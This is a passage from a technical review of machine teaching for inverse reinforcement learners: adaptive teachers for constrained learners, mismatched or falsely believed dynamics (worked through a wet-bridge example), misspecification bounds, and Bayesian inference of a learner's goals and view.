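where the step size α lies between two fixed limits, α_min and α_max. It chooses the largest step that some policy can achieve. To find that step, the teacher tries the midpoint of the range and uses IRL itself to look for a policy with those totals. If it finds one, it searches the upper half of the range, and otherwise the lower half.

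From (1, 0), the largest possible step leads to (5.74, 4.26), where the agent has collected ten objects. The learner still takes only one star, but it now also takes 4.26 pluses. The table compares the two algorithms and shows the learner's return after each arrow.

| Demonstration | ADAWARE-VOL, exact boundary | ADAWARE-VOL, shifted boundary | ADAWARE-LIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0) → 1 | (10, 0) → 1 | (10, 0) → 1 |
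| 2 | (1, 9) → 9.1 | (1.9, 8.1) → 8.29 | (5.74, 4.26) → 4.84 |
| 3 | finished | (1.09, 8.91) → 9.02 | (3.49, 6.51) → 6.86 |
| 4 | finished | (1.01, 8.99) → 9.09 | (2.31, 7.69) → 7.92 |

ADAWARE-LIN roughly halves the distance to 9.1 in each round. It is slower because it does not retain the limit on stars that the learner's first response revealed, so every later demonstration still includes more stars than the learner will take.

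Theorem 3 says that the learner's return rises in every round until it is close to the best acceptable return. The reason is the same inequality that ADAWARE-VOL uses. Let L be the learner's totals before the round and L′ its totals afterwards. Since L′ is the acceptable point nearest to the demonstration, (μ_T − L′)·(x − L′) ≤ 0 for every acceptable point x. Two choices of x are informative:

- If x is the old position L, rearranging gives ‖L′ − L‖² ≤ α w*·(L′ − L). The return therefore rises whenever the learner moves at all.
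- If x is the best acceptable point, rearranging shows that the learner can still gain at most ‖L′ − L‖ · D/α, where D is the diameter of the set of possible totals. A learner that hardly moved therefore has little left to gain.

Together, these imply that if the return rose by ΔR in a round, the remaining gap is at most D√(ΔR/α). Tschiatschek and colleagues obtain nearly the same bound from a geometrical argument, with α − ΔR in place of α. A large gap thus forces a sizeable improvement, and they conclude that the learner comes within 2ε of the best acceptable return after a number of rounds of the order of

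D²/(ε α_min) · log(D/ε).

This bound is very loose, like most in this field. For the star example with an ε of 0.1 and weights of length 1, the constants in the proof give a bound of well over 100,000 rounds, but six demonstrations after the first are enough.

The theorem assumes that the teacher can always find a policy at least α_min ahead of the learner in exactly the direction of w*. This assumption fails, and the theorem no longer applies, when the learner has reached the limits of the environment but not its own best policy. Suppose the star learner is collecting ten pluses. It could gain 0.1 by exchanging a plus for a star, but any step in the direction of w* needs more than ten objects. The teacher then shows the possible policy closest to the point it was aiming for. With an α_min of 1, this is (0.05, 9.95), and the learner needs about 20 rounds to reach (1, 9).

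### Results in the object worlds

Tschiatschek and colleagues tested both algorithms in the object worlds, on the same learners with strict limits that they used for AWARE-CMDP. They compared the algorithms with three teachers that do not adapt. AGNOSTIC demonstrates the optimal policy, AWARE-CMDP is given the learner's limits, and CONSERV cautiously assumes that the learner has all six preferences of L5, the most restricted learner. These are the average rewards of L2, which avoids only the green distractors, over ten random worlds of each size.

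| Teacher | 10 × 10 | 15 × 15 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWARE-CMDP | 7.62 | 7.44 | 7.19 |
| AGNOSTIC | 3.94 | 3.84 | 3.95 |
| CONSERV | 1.68 | 1.67 | 1.62 |
| ADAWARE-VOL, round 3 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 7.29 |
| ADAWARE-VOL, end | 6.85 | 7.06 | 6.77 |
| ADAWARE-LIN, round 3 | 6.14 | 6.28 | 6.37 |
| ADAWARE-LIN, end | 7.64 | 7.53 | 7.29 |

CONSERV performs worst, less than half as well as ignoring the constraints. Its demonstrations are acceptable to L2, so L2 copies them and fails to collect pluses that would also have been acceptable to it. Assuming too many constraints can therefore do more harm than assuming none.

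On the smallest grid, ADAWARE-VOL had closed 97% of the gap between AGNOSTIC and AWARE-CMDP by round 3, and ADAWARE-LIN had closed 60%. ADAWARE-LIN then kept improving and finished ahead, while ADAWARE-VOL lost between 0.4 and 0.7.

Theorem 2 rules out such a decline for a learner that finds the nearest acceptable policy exactly. The simulated learner only approximates that policy. It maximizes entropy with a penalty of 20 for failing to match the demonstration, so it still behaves a little randomly. Tschiatschek and colleagues attribute the decline to the resulting errors in the teacher's estimate.

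The star example shows how such errors add up. Suppose the learner always collects 0.2 fewer pluses than it should. When the teacher shows (1, 9), the learner responds with (1, 8.8), and the teacher wrongly concludes that it accepts at most 8.8 pluses. The teacher then shows (1, 8.8), the learner responds with (1, 8.6), and so on. The return falls from 8.92 to 8.74 to 8.56 and keeps falling, because the teacher never restores the options it has ruled out. With the same learner, ADAWARE-LIN's return would level off at 8.72, because each step starts from the learner's actual behavior. A teacher using ADAWARE-VOL could limit the loss by recording the learner's return in every round and going back to the demonstration that worked best.

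The approximation probably also explains why both adaptive teachers sometimes do slightly better than AWARE-CMDP, which should be impossible. If the learner falls a little short of every demonstration, a teacher may get better performance from it by demonstrating slightly more than its constraints allow.

A reviewer of the paper by Tschiatschek and colleagues asked how the adaptive teachers would perform with learners that have more preferences, such as L3, L4 and L5. The published experiments go up to L3, so there is no evidence of how the teachers perform with L4 and L5, the learners with the fewest options.

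### What the teacher has to observe

A simulation can compute a learner's exact feature expectations, but a real teacher would have to estimate them by watching the learner. In the object worlds, an agent that starts on a star and stays there collects 9.2 discounted stars on average, but the task ends at random, so the total has a standard deviation of about 7.9 across runs. The teacher would need to watch about 6,300 runs in each round to bring the standard error of the average down to 0.1. That might be feasible with a simulated robot but not with a trainee surgeon.

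*Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023) reduces this burden by having the teacher query the learner in selected states instead of observing its whole policy. The teacher infers the learner's current estimate of the reward from the answers and picks the next demonstration accordingly. The experiments include a teacher that chooses its query states at random, to test whether choosing them carefully helps. They leave out teachers that never observe the learner, because earlier work had found that one such teacher, Brown and Niekum's algorithm, did no better than random demonstrations in the same environment.

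The teacher also learns little from feature totals about why the learner refused. With ADAWARE-VOL, the teacher finds out that the learner accepts at most one star in this environment, but not that it dislikes the hazards beside the stars. In a new environment with a star that has no hazard nearby, the old limit would be wrong and the teacher would have to start again. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) examines a similar problem from the learner's side. Even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave several rewards possible, so its method, HSCOT, also chooses which environments to teach in. With the same budget, learners taught this way did better in new environments than those taught uniformly across environments. Varying the environment, for example by moving the hazard away from the star, could presumably also help a teacher understand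 a constraint.

### A learner that remembers earlier lessons

Both algorithms assume that the learner responds only to the latest demonstration. Most learners would probably use all the demonstrations they have seen, and ADAWARE-VOL performs very badly with such learners.

Suppose the star learner averages all the demonstrations so far. After (10, 0) and (1, 9), the average is (5.5, 4.5), so it responds with (1, 4.5). The teacher treats this as the response to (1, 9) alone, concludes that the learner accepts at most 4.5 pluses, and shows (1, 4.5). The new average is (4, 4.5), and the learner again responds with (1, 4.5), which matches the demonstration. The teacher stops, apparently successful, with a return of 5.05 instead of 9.1.

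ADAWARE-LIN can still teach this learner, but slowly. The learner's return passes 5.05 with the sixth demonstration and is only 6.07 after the tenth. Here the teacher would do better to ask the learner to disregard the first lesson, if the learner can.

A learner whose limits change causes a similar difficulty. If a novice surgeon becomes more confident during the lessons, ADAWARE-VOL will never again demonstrate what the novice refused at the start, whereas ADAWARE-LIN will, because its demonstrations keep requiring a little more of the learner.

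### Asking for what the learner refuses

ADAWARE-VOL learns only from refusals, since a demonstration that the learner copies reveals no limit. Every demonstration except the last must therefore show something the learner won't do. For a program in a simulator, the only loss is a few rounds of poor performance. But a person may quit, as a vegetarian might if the first cooking lesson is roast chicken. If the learner's limits are not strict, an early demonstration could also lead it to do something it would rather avoid, before the teacher knows about that limit.

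The protocol allows other starting points, and ADAWARE-LIN could be made gentler. Suppose the teacher never takes a step larger than α = 1 and begins with a learner that collects nothing. It first shows (1, 0.9), which the learner accepts. After that, each demonstration includes at most one star too many. But the return after ten demonstrations is 8.65, which ADAWARE-VOL with an exact boundary exceeds after two. The teacher would have to judge from its knowledge of the learner how much offence a refused demonstration gives, because the model doesn't penalize refusals.

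### Unknown learners outside inverse reinforcement learning

*Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners* (Melo, Guerra and Lopes, 2018) studies a much simpler task, in which a learner estimates an average from examples. If the teacher knows the learner's initial belief and how firmly the learner holds it, one well-chosen example is enough. If the teacher is wrong about either, it assumes the learner has finished after the first example and keeps repeating the true value, so the learner's error shrinks only in proportion to 1/n after n examples.

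The interactive teacher asks for the learner's current estimate in every round, then corrects it with an example that overshoots the true value. For example, if the learner's estimate is 2, the true value is 0 and the learner gives a new example the same weight as its current estimate, the teacher shows −2. In a simulation by Melo and colleagues, four examples with interaction reduced the error as much as 20 without it. They also taught 62 engineering students the average rent in an unnamed city. After 8 and 30 rounds, students' errors were significantly lower with the interactive teacher than with either random examples or a teacher that stopped using the learner's answers after the first three.

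Feedback matters even more when the learner has constraints. Without feedback, Melo and colleagues' learner still reaches the right answer eventually, but the star learner never does, because it returns (1, 0) even after the teacher shows it (10, 0) a thousand times.

Adapting does not always help. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (Chen, Singla and colleagues, 2018) considers learners that hold one hypothesis at a time and replace it when an example contradicts it. If the learner chooses the next hypothesis at random or by a fixed ranking, a teacher that adapts is no faster than one that plans all its examples in advance. An adaptive teacher can be faster if the learner's next choice depends on its current hypothesis, as when it prefers a similar one.

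In *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour*, Cicalese, Filho and colleagues (2020) study a problem closer to that of an unknown feasible set. Their learner may not have access to the correct hypothesis, so the teacher can only aim for the best available approximation. They prove better bounds for learners that move to a hypothesis close to their current one than for learners that may choose the least helpful hypothesis consistent with the examples. The two algorithms for reward learners also need the learner to respond predictably, because both infer what it would accept by assuming that it chose the nearest acceptable policy.

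The more recent *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) separates finding out about the learner from teaching the learner. A robot shows people how it behaves so that they can work out its reward, for example how large the penalty is for driving through mud. It then tests them by asking what it would do in a new situation. Comparing each wrong answer with the correct one gives an inequality, and the next demonstrations target what the person got wrong. The inequalities resemble those in ADAWARE-VOL, but they concern what the person believes about the reward, not what the person is willing to do. Such a test would not reveal that someone is a vegetarian, because a vegetarian can still predict that the cook will roast the chicken.

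## When teacher and learner have different dynamics

In every example so far, the teacher and the learner agree about what each action does. The learner relies on this agreement to interpret demonstrations, because it can infer something about the reward from a choice only if it knows where the choice leads. It also uses the dynamics to plan its own actions.

The teacher's and learner's dynamics can differ in two ways. First, the learner's body or environment may really work differently, as when a person with shaky hands teaches a steady robot. The robot's model of its own movements is correct, so it plans them well and goes wrong only if it mistakes the tremor for intention. Second, both may act in the same environment while the learner believes something false about it, such as that a higher thermostat setting heats a room faster. This learner misreads the demonstration and also plans badly,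 though the two errors sometimes cancel out.

### A steady learner that copies slips

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three states and a single decision. From the starting state, action 1 leads to a good state and action 2 to a bad one, and the agent then stays there forever. The reward per step is 1 in the good state, −1 in the bad state and 0 in the starting state. The learner never slips, but the teacher slips with probability 0.1, in which case action 1 takes it to the bad state.

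With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted weights of the steps after the first add up to 9. The teacher always chooses action 1, so its expected discounted visits are 8.1 to the good state and 0.9 to the bad one. The learner looks for the most random policy with the same expected visits. Because it never slips, it can only reach the bad state by choosing action 2, which it does 10% of the time. Its return is 7.2, the same as the teacher's, although it could have got 9 by always choosing action 1.

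This learner sees which states the teacher visits but not which actions it takes. Viano and colleagues leave out the actions because the right action for reaching a goal depends on the dynamics, so a learner with a different body should not copy the teacher's actions. In this example, however, seeing the actions would have cleared up the misunderstanding, since the teacher chose action 1 every time.

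The direction of the mismatch matters too. If the teacher never slips and the learner slips 10% of the time, the learner can't reach the good state as often as the teacher does. It gets as close as possible by always choosing action 1, which is also its best policy, so it loses nothing by imitating the teacher.

### How the loss grows with the mismatch

Viano and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of dynamics T and T′ by the action whose results differ most:

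d(T, T′) = max over s and a of Σ |T(s′|s,a) − T′(s′|s,a)|,

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The distance lies between 0 and 2. In the example it is 0.2, because the slip moves a probability of 0.1 out of one state and into another.

Their Theorem 1 compares two learners. One sees optimal behaviour in the teacher's dynamics, and the other sees optimal behaviour in its own. If both match what they see, their returns differ by at most

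γ · R_max / (1−γ)² · d(T_L, T_E),

where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward, and T_L and T_E are the dynamics of the learner and the teacher. Each learner gets exactly the return of the behaviour it copies, so the question is how much the best possible return can differ between the two environments. No state can be worth more than R_max/(1−γ) in total, so a step taken with the wrong probabilities changes the expected return by at most d times that amount. Such an error can occur at every step, and with discounting these errors add up to a further factor of γ/(1−γ).

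In the example, the bound is 18 and the actual loss is 1.8. Returns in this environment range from −9 to 9, so the loss could never exceed 18 anyway. Viano and colleagues call their bound tight because the loss in the example, γ/(1−γ) · d, grows in proportion to the mismatch, as the bound does. But the bound has a second factor of 1/(1−γ), and the example doesn't show that this factor is necessary.

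Suppose instead that the slip can happen at every step. The agent starts in the good state, and at each step the teacher has a 1% chance of sliding permanently into the bad state. The learner could stay in the good state forever, but it copies the teacher by deliberately leaving 1% of the time. It loses 1.65 out of a possible 10, and the bound is 1.8. The constant in the bound is about right for repeated slips but much too large for a single one.

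### When no policy matches the demonstration

To match the demonstrated visits, the learner needs action probabilities that add up to 1 in each state and satisfy the visit equations in AWARE-CMDP's linear program. According to Theorem 2 of Viano and colleagues, a match exists exactly when these equations have a solution, which the learner can check by comparing the ranks of two matrices.

As stated, the theorem doesn't require probabilities to be non-negative. For the steady teacher and the slipping learner, the equations have a solution, but it requires the learner to choose action 1 with a "probability" of 1.11 and action 2 with −0.11. A learner that passes the test may therefore still be unable to match the demonstration, although one that fails it certainly cannot.

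*Learner-aware Teaching* used an example with stars and pluses to show that the reachable behaviour nearest to the teacher's can be very bad, and the same can happen when the mismatch is physical. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) takes it as normal that the learner cannot fully copy the expert. It models IRL as a game and looks for a policy that performs well under every reward in a given class. This protects the learner against the worst case, but it doesn't identify what the teacher would have done with the learner's body.

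### A learner that expects interference

Viano and colleagues propose a robust learner, which imagines during training that an opponent sometimes takes control. With probability 1−α, the opponent makes the worst possible move for the learner. Training repeats three steps:

1. The learner works out its best policy against the opponent, using its current weight for each state.
2. It computes the visits that the two of them produce together in the learner's own environment.
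3. It adjusts the weights in the usual way to bring these visits closer to the teacher's.

Once the combined visits of the learner and opponent match the demonstration, the learner acts alone. In the three-state example, an opponent of strength 0.1 accounts for all the visits to the bad state, so the learner always chooses action 1 and gets the full 9. Theorem 4 of Viano and colleagues shows that the loss disappears when the opponent's strength is half the distance between the two dynamics.

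The learner has to guess that strength. If it guesses 0.05 when the teacher slips 10% of the time, it attributes the remaining visits to choice and takes action 2 about 5% of the time, which loses 0.95. A guess of 0.2 loses nothing here, but in general a learner that attributes 20% of moves to interference might ignore something the teacher does deliberately 20% of the time.

The general guarantee is weaker for this learner than for the ordinary one. In the example, Theorem 3 allows a loss of up to 38, compared with 18 for the ordinary learner. Support for the method therefore comes from the constructed example and simulations.

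The main simulations used four grid worlds and an object world with nonlinear rewards. Noise moved the agent to a random cell with a probability between 0 and 0.2 for the teacher and between 0 and 0.1 for the learner. As the teacher's noise increased, the ordinary learner's return fell, while the robust learner stayed closer to the best possible return. When the teacher had little noise, the robust learner sometimes did slightly worse than the ordinary one, which Viano and colleagues attribute to robust training being too cautious. A robust version of another IRL method also outperformed the original on a grid with continuous positions.

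The main plots show results for only the best of four opponent strengths, and a learner would need to know the true reward to choose it this way. Viano and colleagues suggest setting the strength to half the estimated distance between the learner's and teacher's dynamics, which requires at least a rough idea of how the teacher's body or environment works.

### Demonstrating in the learner's own dynamics

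The teacher can also remove the loss by demonstrating with the learner's body. For example, a person with shaky hands could steer the steady robot by remote control, using software that filters out the tremor. Every demonstration ends in the good state, and the ordinary learner copies it and gets 9. Viano and colleagues use this demonstration as the benchmark for measuring the loss, but they don't discuss it as something a teacher might do.

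A teacher who can't operate the learner could discard the failed attempts and show only the successful ones. This works just as well in the example, but it would be dangerous if the learner also slipped and needed to see what happens when a risky move goes wrong.

Discarding failures doesn't help if the slips have changed what the teacher attempts. Suppose a third action leads reliably to a safe state worth 0.5 per step. A teacher that slips 30% of the time can expect only 0.4 per step from action 1, so it always chooses the safe state. A learner that never slips but copies this teacher gets 4.5 instead of 9. The demonstrations contain no failures to discard or to attribute to an imagined opponent.

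Even a learner that knew exactly how often the teacher slips could conclude that the safe state is better than a gamble with a 70% chance of the good state, but it could not tell whether the good state is better than the safe one. A demonstration in the learner's own dynamics would reveal this, because the teacher would then choose action 1.

This remedy requires the teacher to control the learner's body, which is often possible with a robot but not with a trainee surgeon. A machine that teaches people could instead simulate their reaction times and unsteadiness, then compute and demonstrate the best technique for someone with those limits. The quality of the demonstration would depend on how accurate the simulation was.

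### A false belief about a shared environment

If the learner is wrong about an environment it shares with the teacher, the teacher can't demonstrate in "the learner's dynamics", because those dynamics exist only in the learner's model. The following example shows what happens instead.

A teacher and a learner walk to the same place, either over a bridge in 2 steps or by a detour in 6. Each step has a reward of −1, and rewards are not discounted. When the bridge is wet, one crossing in ten ends in a fall, which has a reward of −100. A wet crossing has an average return of −12, compared with −6 for the detour, so the teacher takes the detour.

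The learner has the correct penalty for a fall but models the bridge as always safe. Under that model, the teacher's detour adds four steps with no practical benefit, so the learner infers that the teacher dislikes bridges. If c is the penalty for using a bridge, the demonstration implies that −2 − c ≤ −6, so c is at least 4. The learner then avoids the bridge on dry days as well, which wastes four steps each time. Showing the same detour on more wet days makes the learner more confident that the teacher dislikes bridges.

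This resembles the mistake of a learner with a missing feature, but adding a wetness sensor would not necessarily correct it, because the learner may already detect that the planks are wet but have a world model in which wetness does not make them slippery.

On wet days, the false penalty keeps the learner from acting on its false belief. If the teacher corrects only the penalty, by saying that it doesn't mind bridges, the learner will start crossing in the rain. A learner with a false belief about the world can therefore do worse with the correct reward than with the wrong one.

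### Correcting the belief or working around it

The table shows the learner's average return after different lessons. All the lessons include the detour on a wet day.

| What the teacher adds | Wet day | Dry day |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −6 | −6 |
| A statement that it doesn't mind bridges | −12 | −2 |
| A dry-day crossing, to a learner with one feature for all bridges | −9 | −4 |
| A dry-day crossing, to a learner with a separate feature for wet bridges | −6 | −2 |
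| A statement that one wet crossing in ten ends in a fall | −6 | −2 |

Adding the dry-day crossing can make a learner with one feature for all bridges less safe. The detour implied that c is at least 4, and the crossing implies that it is at most 4, so c must be exactly 4. The learner therefore rates the two routes as equally good in all weather. If it chooses at random between equally good routes, it now crosses the wet bridge half the time.

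A learner with a separate feature for wet bridges wrongly concludes that the teacher dislikes wet bridges in particular. It behaves correctly here, but the error can reappear in a new situation. If roadworks lengthen the detour to 10 steps, the detour is still better than a wet crossing, which is worth −12. But the learner knows only that the wet-bridge penalty is at least 4. If it assumes a penalty of 5, it values the wet crossing at −7 and crosses.

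Stating the fact avoids this problem because the learner can recalculate for a detour of any length. The learner can also use the correct risk of falling to reinterpret the old demonstration. The detour then makes sense without any dislike of bridges, and implies only that any liking the teacher has for them is too weak to outweigh a difference of six steps. The result in the table depends on the learner not assuming a dislike without evidence. A dry-day crossing would provide evidence against a dislike, so the two remedies work better together than alone.

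To state the fact, the teacher has to know which of the learner's beliefs is false. If it has a model of everything the learner believes, it could search for the smallest correction that makes its own behaviour look sensible, and explain only that. The 6-step detour looks sensible once the learner believes that slightly more than 4% of wet crossings end in a fall. But the smallest correction is not always the most useful. A learner that believes the risk is 5% values a wet crossing at −7 and would still choose it over a 10-step detour, so the teacher should give the true figure of 10%.

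The teacher also has to consider what the learner thinks the teacher believes. The survey *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022) classifies research by the models that people and AI systems have of the task and of each other, and found that most research leaves out deeper levels of nested beliefs. In the bridge example, one more level changes the result. If the learner knows that the teacher considers wet planks slippery, it doesn't mistake the detour for a dislike of bridges. But if it still disagrees about the planks, it crosses in the rain.

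### Inferring false beliefs from known tasks

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, study a demonstrator who has false beliefs about the dynamics. They watch a person perform tasks with known rewards, assume that the person acts nearly optimally given their beliefs, and look for the dynamics that make the observed actions most likely. They then use these inferred dynamics to interpret the person's behaviour on tasks with unknown rewards.

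One task is usually not enough to infer what a person believes their actions do. If the person always tries to reach the same target, a model in which every action leads straight to that target fits anything they do. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks, and also tried requiring each action in the model to have the effect of some real action, perhaps a different one. This restriction helped when the simulated person's errors followed a consistent pattern, but had mixed effects when the errors varied from place to place.

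In a simulation on a 7 × 7 grid, the demonstrator had mixed up its controls, so pressing "left" might move it down. An IRL algorithm that assumed the demonstrator knew the real controls learned the wrong rewards. The same algorithm learned accurate rewards when it used the demonstrator's inferred beliefs about the controls. Inferring the rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than random, but much worse than inferring the beliefs first.

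Reddy and colleagues also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft. The players' actions made more sense for a slower version of the game than for the real one. The researchers then added software that estimated where the player expected to go next and chose the action that would take the craft there. With this help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

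The experiment with people tested this assistance, not reward learning, so only the grid simulation provides evidence that inferred beliefs lead to better rewards. The assistance does suggest another remedy for the bridge. The teacher could make the learner's belief true by putting grit on the planks, so that the bridge is as safe as the learner thinks.

A teacher could use the same kind of inference on its learner. For example, it could ask the learner to cross the river as fast as possible without falling, and watch whether the learner takes the wet bridge. Reddy and colleagues cite a similar method by Rafferty and colleagues for educational games, which infers a student's false beliefs from how the student plays and uses them to choose personalized hints. That method selects from a fixed list of possible beliefs, so the designer has to anticipate the student's mistake.

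### Steering someone without changing their mind

A helper may be able to prevent the consequences of another agent's false belief without correcting it. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies two agents that have the same reward but different models of how the world works. The helper, which has the correct model, commits to a policy, and the other agent then chooses what it considers the best response. One example is a self-driving car whose driver overestimates rare dangers and sometimes overrides the car unnecessarily.

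At the bridge, the helper might control a gate and commit to delaying the learner by five steps on wet days. The learner still thinks the bridge is safe, but now expects the crossing to take seven steps and chooses the detour, so the delay never happens. Unlike an inferred dislike of bridges, the commitment has no effect on dry days.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues bound how much the helper can lose by wrongly assuming that the other agent has the correct model. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss compared with the best joint policy is at most 2d/(1−γ)², where d is the distance between the two models. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound exceeds the whole range of returns once d is above 0.05. They also give conditions under which the helper gains from knowing the other agent's model. In simulations of food gathering and driving, this knowledge led to much higher returns.

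*Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, reports experiments in which a helper could be useful even if its beliefs about the person's model were inaccurate. But steering works only while the helper is present. When the gate is gone, the learner will cross the wet bridge, because it has learned nothing about the planks. Dimitrakakis and colleagues describe their subject as joint action rather than teaching.

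### How much a small error can matter

The bridge learner goes wrong because its belief is badly wrong, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that in the worst case any error in the dynamics is enough. They measure the distance between two rewards by how differently the rewards rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 for most pairs. Their Theorem 5 shows that if the learner's transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed on the distance between the inferred reward and the true one. The theorem covers nearly all the usual models of the demonstrator, including maximum causal entropy.

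The proof uses rewards that depend on where an action actually leads. One of Skalse and Abate's examples is a slippery grid, where the action "right" moves the agent right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability, and the other actions slip in the same way. The following two rewards, with numbers added for illustration, look the same there:

- Reward A gives 1 for every move to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for every move to the left.
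- Reward B gives −1 for a straight move to the right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for moves to the left.

On the slippery grid, "right" is worth 1 on average under both A and B, "left" is worth −1, and "up" and "down" are worth 0, so a teacher there behaves the same whichever reward is true. But on a grid where moves never slip, going right is better under A and going left is better under B. A learner that assumes the teacher's moves never slip may therefore infer A when the true reward is B, and go in the wrong direction.

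The smaller the error in the dynamics, the more extreme the rewards must be for it to change an action's value by a given amount. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes, and the probability of the first is 0.50 in one model and 0.51 in the other. For the action to be worth 1 on average in the first model and −1 in the second, the first outcome must be worth −99 and the second 101. Few real tasks have such large rewards that nearly cancel out.

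This explains how the theorem fits with the bound of Viano and colleagues, in which the loss is proportional to the mismatch, because their bound also contains the largest reward. Here the distance between the models is 0.02, and 0.02 × 101 = 2.02, just enough to cover the change from 1 to −1. A small error is dangerous only if the rewards can be very large compared with the differences between the available actions.

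Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards might avoid their result, as long as the true reward remains among them. They also point out that their definition is worst-case, so a single bad pair of rewards rules out a guarantee. Their result is a good reason to test an inferred reward before trusting it in new dynamics, but it doesn't show that small errors usually cause large ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) continues this analysis and examines how much of the error must be removed before the inferred reward is accurate.

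Other errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate note that a learner can be completely wrong about how randomly the teacher acts and still infer a reward that ranks policies correctly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is because a change in randomness is equivalent to multiplying the whole reward by a constant. The same paper proves that if a teacher is slightly mistaken about the reward, the inferred reward carries over to new dynamics about as well as the teacher's own version would. This helps little in the bridge example, where the learner needs a penalty of at least 4 to explain behaviour that involved no penalty.

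### Most methods adapt the learner

*Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of learners that see states but not actions, reviews several methods for coping with different dynamics. In one, the learner matches an intermediate distribution of states that is kept close to the expert's. Others filter the demonstrations by feasibility, as some constrained learners do. All of these methods change the learner or filter what it sees, and none changes how the teacher demonstrates. The same is true of Viano and colleagues' robust learner.

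*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) also concentrates on the learner. It bounds the error that a wrong transition model causes when a learner infers rewards from people's preferences. A teacher could use such a bound to judge whether a mismatch is worth correcting, but not to choose a demonstration.

*More Than Irrational* (2025) comes closer to adaptive teaching. It describes an AI assistant for people whose beliefs are wrong because their memory of earlier observations has faded. The assistant infers how limited a person's memory is and can give reminders. Each reminder carries a penalty, so the assistant has a reason to give one only when it is likely to help. But the person is making decisions with known goals, not learning a reward from the assistant.

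None of these works has a teacher choose demonstrations for a reward learner whose model of the dynamics is known to be false. Such a teacher would predict which reward the learner will infer under its false model, what the learner will do with that reward, and what will actually happen as a result. This could justify leaving the learner with a wrong reward. Suppose the bridge learner has only one feature for bridges and always assumes that wet planks aren't slippery. It gets −6 every day if it thinks the teacher dislikes bridges, whereas with the true reward it gets −12 on wet days and −2 on dry ones. The teacher should then leave it with the wrong reward wherever it rains on more than 40% of days.

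## Inferring what the learner is like, and the cost of inferring wrongly

The teacher at the bridge could choose the right lesson only because it knew that the learner thought wet planks were safe. Usually a teacher has to work out such things from the learner's behaviour, which often has several explanations. For example, a learner that walks past a key may not want it, or may not have seen it.

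Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2023), in *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind*, tested a teacher that makes this kind of inference before choosing a demonstration. Their learners are not reward learners, because they already know their goal and need the demonstration only to learn where things are. But as with a reward learner, the teacher has to choose a demonstration while still unsure what the learner is like.

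### Watching first, then choosing a demonstration

Each learner wants to open a door of one of four colours and needs the key of the same colour. Depending on the learner, it sees the 3 × 3 cells in front of it, the 5 × 5 cells in front of it, or the whole grid. The teacher does not know which door the learner wants to open or how much it sees. It first watches the learner on an 11 × 11 grid with four keys and four doors, then teaches it on a 33 × 33 grid with the same objects spread over nine rooms.

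The teacher starts by treating every combination of goal g and view v as equally likely. After each action a, it updates the probability b(g, v) by Bayes' rule:

new b(g, v) ∝ old b(g, v) · π̂(a | g, v, m_v).

Here m_v is what a learner with view v would know about the grid by then, and π̂ is the teacher's model of how such a learner chooses actions. The teacher then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if the learner turns away from the purple key, "purple goal, full view" becomes much less likely, but "purple goal, small view" remains plausible because a learner with a small view may not have seen the key.

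The teacher then picks the demonstration d with the highest expected utility,

U(d) = Σ b(g, v) · R(g, v | d) − α · length(d) / length of the longest demonstration,

where the sum runs over all goals and views. R(g, v | d) is the reward that this kind of learner would get after seeing d. To estimate it, the teacher works out which cells the learner would see during the demonstration and simulates its search for the key and the door. The reward is close to 1 if the learner opens the door quickly and 0 if it runs out of time.

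The second term is the cost of teaching, with α set to 0.6, so the longest demonstration, which shows all eight objects, has a cost of 0.6. Shorter demonstrations show the key and door of a single colour or a random selection of objects.

### What the teacher gains by watching

Grislain and colleagues ran 400 trials for each view. They compared two teachers that watch the learner:

- The exact-model teacher knows how the learner chooses its actions.
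- The approximate-model teacher assumes that a learner takes nearly the shortest path to an object whose location it knows, and otherwise moves at random. In fact, the learners explore systematically, always taking the action that will reveal the most.

The table gives the average utility when the teacher watched a full episode, then when it watched only the first ten actions. The last three teachers never watch, so their two figures differ only by chance.

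| Teacher | View of 3 | View of 5 | Full view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows everything about the learner | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.70 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| Exact model | 0.64 / 0.39 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| Approximate model | 0.54 / −0.03 | 0.62 / 0.14 | 0.85 / 0.63 |
| Gives the best demonstration for the average learner | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.33 / 0.36 | 0.79 / 0.79 |
| Shows everything | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.31 / 0.31 |
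| Guesses the goal and view at random | 0.01 / −0.01 | 0.17 / 0.18 | 0.76 / 0.76 |

After watching a limited-view learner for a full episode, the exact-model teacher did about as well as the teacher that knew everything. Even the approximate-model teacher achieved nearly twice the utility of the best teacher that didn't watch. Learners with a full view can find their door after any demonstration, so the teacher gains little by knowing more about them.

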